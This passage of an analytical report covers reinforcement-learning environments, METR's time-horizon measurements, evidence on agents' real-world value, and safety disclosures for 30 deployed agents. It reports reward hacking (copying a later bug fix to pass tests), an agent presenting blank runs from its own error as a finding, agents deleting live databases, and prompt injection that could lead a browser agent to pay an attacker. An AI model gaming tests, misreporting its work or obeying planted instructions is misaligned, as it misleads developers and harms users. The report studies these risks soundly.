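Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, programmers keep every past version of a project, so an environment maker can create a coding task by rewinding a project to the day before someone fixed a bug. If the maker forgets to delete the later versions, the model can copy the fix from them, pass the tests and get full marks.

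The update then makes the model more likely to look up the answer next time. The developer has paid for the task and the computing, but has trained a habit that is useless in real work, where nobody has fixed the bug yet. The model's scores rise anyway, so the developer may not notice until customers complain.

Extra computing power can make this worse. If a model finds a loophole once in every 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 6 per cent chance of finding it in 64 attempts, but will almost certainly find it in 10,000. Training then reinforces the use of the loophole as it would any other successful method.

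Prevention depends on careful people, who are harder to add than chips. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader takes "many many iterations", and others said that managing contractors and controlling quality limited their growth more than finding experts did. Contractors may also use a language model to write tasks they were hired to write themselves.

Plato, a startup that simulates office jobs, grades the agent's process as well as its result, including whether it followed the rules. This would catch a model that copied a finished fix, if the grader recognises copying. But a more complicated grader can have its own loopholes, especially if it relies on a language model's judgement. Wing VC argues that checking gets harder as models improve. Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though their interviewees still ranked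 it as a top concern.

Long office tasks are the most exposed to grading errors, because a grader can check a listing's price far more easily than the quality of a legal review. These tasks could also give agent companies access to the money employers now spend on wages. A developer that spends more on environments for such tasks may just get a model that is better at making its work look finished.

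### Do the skills carry over to ordinary work?

Even when an agent succeeds in a copied application without cheating, the success is valuable only if the skill works elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X in August 2025 that he was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning. He distrusted reward functions and doubted that people learn intellectual work this way. In a podcast interview that October, he compared the method to sucking supervision through a straw.

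He objects that the model has to learn about everything it did from one grade at the end. In the Lisbon example, a successful attempt might include a dozen pointless clicks, and the update strengthens those clicks along with the useful ones. Pointless clicks also appear in failures, so their effects tend to cancel out over many attempts, but this takes a lot of computing. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

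This matters for carry-over because a model can earn the same grade with a general skill or with a trick that happens to work in one copied website. Karpathy accepts that the method works to some extent. Barber and Denain quote his view that models trained across varied environments "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

Those who expect more scale to be enough think the training tasks need to be varied. A trick that works on one website fails on the next, so a model trained on enough different tasks should do best by learning what they have in common. Wing VC compares large-scale practice in environments to the internet text that gave language models their general abilities. Kourabi and Patel argue that scaling up reinforcement learning is the critical path to further progress, and point to OpenAI's gains from a single pretrained model as proof that it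 works.

Those gains are strong evidence that reinforcement learning improves models, but weaker evidence that the improvement carries over to tasks they weren't trained on. OpenAI was buying tasks in many fields at the time, so a better score in one field could come from direct practice. To tell the difference, a developer would have to train a model on some applications and test it on very different ones.

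Reports from suppliers and developers suggest that skills carry over only partly from one kind of task to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51 per cent. Agents left out required changes or relied on information that later documents had replaced. Strong coding skills evidently hadn't prevented these careless mistakes on long tasks.

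Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, concludes that each industry needs its own environments. He also estimates that their complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. Wu sells specialised environments, so he has a commercial interest in both claims. But developers keep paying for separate environments in finance, medicine and law, which they would have less reason to do if training on coding tasks prepared agents well enough for those fields.

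The scaling strategy could still work if carry-over is weak, because a rich developer could build copies of most common software. At the prices above, 1,000 high-quality copies with 300 tasks each would cost about $600 million, plus $720 million for computing. That is close to the amount Anthropic reportedly discussed. Agents would get practice in the applications but wouldn't learn how each customer uses them. Riley reports that Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other chief executive, warns that high benchmark scores don't guarantee success with a particular company's software, rules and unusual cases.

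Mercor now builds separate tests and training for individual companies. If most customers need this, selling agents will involve a lot of custom work for each one, and profit margins will be lower than for ordinary software. Kourabi and Patel are confident in reinforcement learning, but in the near term they expect agents to help experts such as consultants and software engineers. They think full automation is more likely in short, repetitive work such as call centres.

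## What agents can finish and what their buyers gain

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from the evaluation group METR. It treats tasks that take a skilled person longer as harder, and rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. By this measure agents have improved very quickly, and the strongest can now finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week. The evidence that buyers gain much from agents is weaker.

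### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), after giving people and models the same tasks. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person one second and the longest 16 hours. Each task comes with all the information needed to do it, and a program can check the result.

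According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates.

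METR then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores where they find it. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

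A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a company could split them among a thousand people.

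### From two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues measured the length of tasks by how long they take people. They found that the length AI systems could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. They calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month within five years.

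The pace has since increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. But the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) shows how fast forecasts went out of date. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By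 May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published on 20 November and covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is over 17 times the length of task that GPT-5 completes half the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase takes about 15 months, close to the time between GPT-5's release and METR's update.

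The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis of METR's time-horizon data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the lengths rose by 28 to 47 per cent when failed human attempts were included. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the lengths would change by a factor of 2.3. With an error of up to that size, a measured 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

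The estimates also depend on analysts' choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' 50 per cent lengths by up to 20 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because it was on the harder part of the scale.

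In METR's update, agents did less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

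### Why 80 per cent is much harder than 50

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use to most buyers. How much shorter a task must be for the agent to become dependable depends on how failures arise. The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work, like the constant error rate per step in the flight-booking example. Success then has a half-life, as a radioactive material does:

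S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the success rate S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, where h is the length of task an agent completes half the time. The tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time should therefore be about a third as long. For 99 per cent success, the length falls to 0.0145h, or about two minutes for GPT-5.

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues gave task lengths of 25 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and just over two hours at 50 per cent, a ratio of about 0.2. These match GPT-5's figures. With a constant failure rate, the gap would have been narrower, and GPT-5's 80 per cent length would have been 44 minutes.

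| Time a person needs | GPT-5's success with a constant failure rate | GPT-5's success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5 failed more often at short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and would have succeeded more often at long ones. Length therefore explains only part of the failures. Some short tasks require something GPT-5 can't do at all, and it has no difficulty with any part of some long ones. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks near its limit on every attempt.

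A company that learns which jobs its agent does dependably can delegate those and get a success rate far above the average. But it has to find those jobs by trying them, because it can't assume that a short job is safe to delegate. METR doesn't publish the length of task that agents can complete 99 per cent of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Many businesses would need that figure before they let an agent work without supervision.

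### Freelance projects and office work

The *Remote Labor Index* tests work closer to what a buyer would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI's research arm built it from real freelance jobs, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version.

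Agents still fail most of these projects, but they are improving quickly. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 scores of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives that month's top score as 16.1 per cent. Stronger models have come out since then, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

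Even the best score, 15.8%, wouldn't necessarily save a client money. The average project was worth about $580, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158). The agent would be cheaper than the professional only if its attempts cost less than about $92 on average, not counting the time the client spends rejecting about five bad results for each good one. This assumes that the projects Fable 5 completed were worth the average amount. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the agent would spend much less per acceptable result.

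Rejecting bad work can take skill. One job required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and untextured. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, the agent passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. A company that relies on one agent to check another could therefore greatly overestimate its agents' success.

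The index also conflicts with METR's central assumption, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't transcribe music, which a trained person can do quickly, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The pattern may change as models improve, but for now task length is a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete grew at similar rates in these fields but differed greatly between them, and expects it to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

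Results are similar for office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on jobs that the research group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning studies. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have sent all of the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a finding about the models it was testing.

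Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard for an employee. Even passing such tests would not show that a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in benchmarks like the *Remote Labor Index* are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a job involves working out what needs doing.

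### Agents inside the companies that make them

OpenAI has some of the best evidence on real work, because its researchers use its agents every day. It published its data on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models.

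On METR's tasks, by contrast, the best models can finish work lasting about a week. If they succeed half the time at that length, agents can handle tasks roughly 10 to 20 times as long in METR's tests as in OpenAI's own research. The true ratio is uncertain because METR and OpenAI chose and timed their tasks differently.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even wider at higher reliability. Naam extrapolated METR's scale using an index of benchmark scores and estimated that the best models in September could complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80 per cent of the time. That length was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

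These larger ratios are less convincing. METR hadn't measured the 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation. Some of the tasks that employees give an agent may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no agent could reach 80 per cent. OpenAI's agents fell below 80 per cent after about 12 minutes but completed nearly half of the tasks lasting several hours, as one would expect if many tasks failed for reasons unrelated to length. Still, Naam is right that agents do much worse on the work people actually give them, and the 46 per cent figure shows this without extrapolation.

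### Do agents make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran its best-known experiment on this question with 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

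That slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took an estimated 4 per cent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

The follow-up probably missed some of the gain. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. The refusal of so many programmers to give up AI is also evidence that they find it useful. METR concluded that programmers were probably getting more out of AI than a year earlier, but that it couldn't tell from its data how much more, and it began redesigning the experiment.

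The programmers' mistake in the first trial matters more today than the 19 per cent figure. Even after finishing their work, they were wrong about the direction of the effect on it. Company surveys rely on similar impressions, usually from managers who are further from the work.

Agents may help most at the companies that build them. Newsroom America describes a METR study from early November which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, the gain comes from skilled staff with the newest models and plenty of computing power, working in a field where computers can check many of the results, a combination few buyers have.

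### What companies report, and what they pay

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at companies around the world in the summer of 2025. It found that 23 per cent of their organisations were extending agents across some part of the business, and another 39 per cent were still experimenting with them. When asked about AI of any kind, 39 per cent of respondents said it had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5 per cent.

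Bain, another consultancy, found in its 2026 survey that 40 per cent of companies had savings below 10 per cent. Other companies may have saved more, and 10 per cent of a big department's costs is a lot of money. But the cost of running agents can cancel out small savings. A department that costs $10 million a year gains nothing if it saves 8 per cent of that on labour but spends $500,000 on tokens and $300,000 on staff to supervise the agents.

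Complaints about cost became more common during 2026, and Forrester found that some of Anthropic's customers had cut back their use. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Someone paid $1 million a year earns about $4,000 per working day, so a $23,000 bill is nearly six times their daily pay. That may be worthwhile for a company developing AI models if it brings a better model forward by a week, but few other employers could justify it.

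Progress on long tasks makes this problem worse, because token use grows faster than the length of the job. A job that fails after fifty steps also costs more than one that fails after five. Falling token prices help, but a buyer who responds by assigning longer jobs can still pay more overall.

The large growth in Anthropic's sales suggests that many buyers think agents are worth the money. Businesses that pay by the token can stop at any time, so their repeated spending is better evidence than survey answers. But some spending comes from trials, from firms that fear falling behind competitors, and from managers who reward staff for using AI. Sales figures indicate the minimum that customers hope to gain, but they can't show whether customers gained it.

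### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the first large claims about replacing labour with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. The company said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25 per cent less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

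In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as proof that the experiment had failed.

Klarna kept the assistant, however. In November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million. The people Klarna recruited took the cases that the assistant handled badly. Klarna's experience supports Kourabi and Patel's expectation that automation will go furthest in short, repetitive work, though some customers in any call centre have problems that are neither short nor repetitive.

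Klarna produced all these figures itself, and for much of the period it was preparing for its public share sale in September 2025. Its figure of 853 "equivalent" staff is an estimate of workload, so it doesn't show that 853 people lost their jobs. If the savings are accurate, $60 million is roughly 2 per cent of Klarna's 2024 revenue of about $2.8 billion and a third of its adjusted operating profit of about $180 million that year. Most of the McKinsey respondents who saw any effect on operating profit put it below 5 per cent, so Klarna's result is far from typical.

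### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks. It also blamed products relabelled as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

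Gartner's forecast has a year left and could still prove right or wrong. Gartner didn't publish a list of projects to track, and companies seldom announce that they have dropped a pilot. Two of the problems it cited have clearly appeared, since customers complain about cost and many report small savings. But agents have also become much more capable since June 2025, when METR measured the best of them at under two hours. A project cancelled because the agent kept failing might succeed with a current model.

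The 40 per cent cancellation rate that Gartner forecasts would be unremarkable, since S&P Global reported in 2025 that the average company had scrapped 46 per cent of its AI pilots before putting them to use. Spending on the surviving projects matters more to investors than the number of cancellations, and it can grow even when many projects are cancelled. A company that tries ten agents, cancels five and spends ten times as much on the rest has a cancellation rate above Gartner's forecast and a much larger budget for agents.

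### Productivity in the wider economy

Gains large enough to justify the investment should eventually appear in national statistics. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

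Large gains in one occupation can barely show up in the national figures. If agents made workers who earn 3 per cent of all wages 20 per cent more productive, output would rise by only about 0.6 per cent. Spread over two years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Furman's judgement is therefore compatible with big improvements in programming, but it counts against claims that agents are already transforming office work in general.

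These statistics also miss some of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. Most people use it through chat products, so little of this can be due to agents. But competition could pass the gains from agents on to customers in the same way. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, policyholders benefit and no insurer's profit rises.

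### Why strong tests bring modest returns

Slow adoption is the most hopeful explanation for the difference between tests and surveys. McKinsey's respondents answered before GPT-5 came out, and companies need time to reorganise work around a new tool. This must account for part of the difference, but it can't explain OpenAI's results. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models and know how to use them, yet their agents still fail at more than half of tasks lasting a few hours.

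The choice of test tasks also helps explain why agents do better on tests than in real work. METR needs tasks that a program can grade, and developers train agents heavily on the same kind of task. Real work often has no such grader. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it relied on automatic checks. A project's maintainers might refuse code that passes every test, for instance because nobody else could understand it.

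METR's human timings also come from people who are new to the project, which makes tasks look longer than they are for the staff who normally do them. If an outsider needs two hours to fix a bug and the programmer who wrote the code needs 30 minutes, an agent that fixes it has completed a "two-hour" task but saved the company half an hour at most. Participants in METR's first trial knew their projects very well, which probably contributed to the slowdown.

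Checking the work then uses up much of the time saved. Suppose a job takes T hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work take c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person has to redo every failed job, the expected time is:

c + (1 − p) × T

A person who uses an agent for a two-hour job has to instruct it, check its work and redo the job if it fails. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the expected time to 1.5 hours, a saving of 25 per cent. An 80 per cent success rate cuts it to 0.9 hours, a saving of 55 per cent. If instructing and checking take 75 minutes, the job takes 12.5 per cent longer with the agent that succeeds half the time, and the saving at 80 per cent success falls to 17.5 per cent. These figures assume that the person catches every mistake. An undetected error in a contract or a payment can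 cost far more than the time saved.

The time spent checking agents' work and agents' lack of context are the best-supported explanations, because they account for the weak results at OpenAI and Epoch as well as in ordinary companies. They also suggest returns will arrive unevenly. An agent that meets 65 per cent of the criteria saves little, since someone has to find and repair the other 35 per cent. Once it is dependable enough for people to stop checking, nearly all the labour cost disappears at once. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group has partly automated that step in its own work.

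This gives buyers a financial reason to stop checking as early as they can, and METR's first trial suggests that people are poor judges of how well AI is working for them. A company that stops checking too soon will record the savings before it discovers the errors.

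## What developers disclose about 30 deployed agents

When a company stops checking its agent's work, the agent's mistakes can do harm directly, because the agent takes the action itself. A chat model usually does harm through a person who acts on its answer and may notice the error first.

Agents can carry out deliberate misuse directly. *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a criminal who gets malicious code from a chatbot still has to deploy it, whereas an agent can hack a website by itself. Agents in commercial use have already caused direct harm by accident. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

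The difference is a matter of degree, because an agent that asks for approval before every payment still leaves the last step to a person. How much harm an agent can do directly depends on what it is allowed to do without approval, how well its developer has tested it and whether someone can stop it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on developers for this information.

### How the researchers chose the 30 agents

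In the 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues collected what developers had made public about their agents. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and screened them by hand. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer and handle loosely worded requests.

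An agent also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. Devin, Cursor and Sierra's agent were among the 95 but not the final 30, probably because each specialises in one kind of work. Claude Code stayed in because it can do general tasks by writing code.

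The final list has 12 chat products with agent tools, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for jobs such as updating customer records. It describes the market on 31 December 2025, before Muse and Dots existed.

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each agent, from price to memory and stop controls, for a total of 1,350. Seven researchers each filled in certain fields for all 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, plus corrections from developers, and ran no tests of their own. "None found" in the Index therefore means the researchers found no public information. They wrote "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist.

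### What is missing about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover built-in safeguards, isolation from other systems, the risks a developer assessed, its internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight for each of the 30 agents), or 56 per cent. The safety fields make up 18 per cent of the Index but well over half of the 227 blank entries on the AI Agent Index website.

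The breakdown by type comes from the first version of the study, which counted 133 blanks.

| Type of agent | Products | Usual autonomy level | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1–L3 | 41 of 96 (43%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4–L5 | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1–L2 during design, L3–L5 in use | 67 of 104 (64%) |

University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 64 per cent for browser agents and 63 per cent for enterprise agents, as does the study. The labels must be swapped, since eight fields for 13 enterprise products make 104 entries. The mistake hardly matters because the percentages are almost equal.

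Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Nine had published capability scores, often without any safety results. Developers did better on security flaws, with 18 agents covered by a programme that lets outsiders report them. Such programmes are useful, but outsiders often find a flaw only after customers have started using the product.

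Only four agents had their own safety evaluations: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These appear in system cards, documents in which a developer describes a system's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, for example, explains that the company added safeguards because the agent could run code and would reach more users than Operator had. OpenAI also decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered further protections under its internal safety rules.

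Even four may be too high a count. For Claude Code, the Index cites a section on misuse by agents in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that Claude Code runs on. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

Tests of the underlying model can't replace tests of the agent. Suppose a model follows hidden instructions on one in 100 malicious web pages. This might produce a misleading summary in a chat product, but a payment to the attacker in a browser agent logged in to a bank. The scaffold can also change how often the attack succeeds. A filter might remove the hidden text before the model reads it, or the agent's memory might store the text and return it to the model at later steps.

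Enterprise developers tend to treat safety as data security and compliance. Many hold certificates showing that they control access to customers' data, but these don't show whether an agent will follow instructions in a malicious email. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

Breeze also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides what the agent should do. If a Breeze agent sends the wrong price to a thousand people, any of the three could be at fault. OpenAI can't test every tool that customers connect, and customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who read only the model's documentation may feel safer than they should.

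### How much agents do without their users

The autonomy levels in the table describe the user's role. At L1 the user directs the work, and at L2 the user and the agent share the planning and execution. At L3 the agent takes the lead and consults the user. At L4 the user only approves certain steps or helps when the agent gets stuck, and at L5 the user can only observe.

In the flight-booking example, an L1 product finds flights when the traveller asks, and she chooses one and pays for it. An L3 agent handles most of the booking but asks whether she would accept a Monday evening departure. An L4 agent asks only for approval of the payment, and an L5 agent only sends her the confirmation number.

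A product's level can change with its settings. Claude Code works much like a chatbot when it is only making a plan, but reaches L4 if the user lets it act without asking. HubSpot requires approval for Breeze's actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can run without approval, so an office worker may never see them at work.

Browser agents are the most autonomous type. The AI Agent Index places Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, at autonomy level L4 or L5 because its researchers never saw Comet ask for approval. Users can stop Comet at any time but have little opportunity to correct it while it works. The researchers found no information on isolation, internal safety results, outside testing or benchmark scores, which make up half of the safety fields. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, and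 outside security researchers have found prompt injection attacks that worked on Comet.

Comet is fairly typical of highly autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index places 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, and the developers of nine of them disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers more often documented stop controls, describing a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. But four agents, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, had no documented stop option even though they can run on their own. On some enterprise platforms, a business can only stop every agent at once, which it may hesitate to do when just one is misbehaving.

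### Agents that look like human visitors

People often can't tell when they are dealing with someone else's agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Enterprise developers generally let the businesses that use their platforms decide whether to disclose this.

Websites can also have trouble recognising agents. A browser normally sends a short line of text that identifies its software, and a site can see the internet address a request comes from. Developers published stable identifying text and addresses for only seven agents, which would let a site recognise them. Six agents sent text resembling that of Google's Chrome browser and used home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify that they came from it.

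Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant, so rules written for automated crawlers shouldn't apply. This argument is reasonable for reading a public page but weaker when the agent buys something or uses an account, because the shop may need to find out who made a mistake or limit a flood of automated orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 over Comet's failure to identify itself. But developers who do identify their agents risk losing access, since businesses such as Resy refuse to serve agents.

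### Three suppliers and shared failures

Outside China, almost all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and Chinese developers run their own models. A price rise, an outage or a faulty update at one supplier can therefore affect many products at once.

Sharing models makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose every model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in any month, independently of the others. If 30 agents ran on 30 different models, an average of 0.3 agents would fail per month, usually one at a time. If ten agents ran on each of three models, the average would still be 0.3, but at least ten agents would fail together in about 3 per cent of months (1 − 0.99³).

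Failures that happen together are worse because the backups fail too. A company that keeps a second agent in reserve gains little if both use the same model. An attacker's hidden instruction that works against one product may also work against others built on the same model, unless their developers have added different safeguards.

Stein describes how this could affect the financial system. If many banking agents responded to the same news by withdrawing money, they could cause a bank run faster than people would. Stein says such system-wide risks are still mostly theoretical. Outages and price rises are a more immediate concern.

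Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model suppliers. Customers can then switch suppliers after an obvious failure, such as an outage, but not in response to a flaw that nobody has noticed. A replacement model may use the same tools differently, so customers should test the agent again before relying on it.

Dependence on a few models has a safety advantage because evaluators can concentrate on three families, and a supplier that fixes a flaw in a model improves every product built on it. That advantage doesn't extend to flaws in each agent's tools, memory and permissions, where public information is scarcest.

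### What 177,000 tools allow agents to do

An agent can do direct harm only if it has a tool that changes something. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, the standard Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to outside tools. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools published for the protocol.

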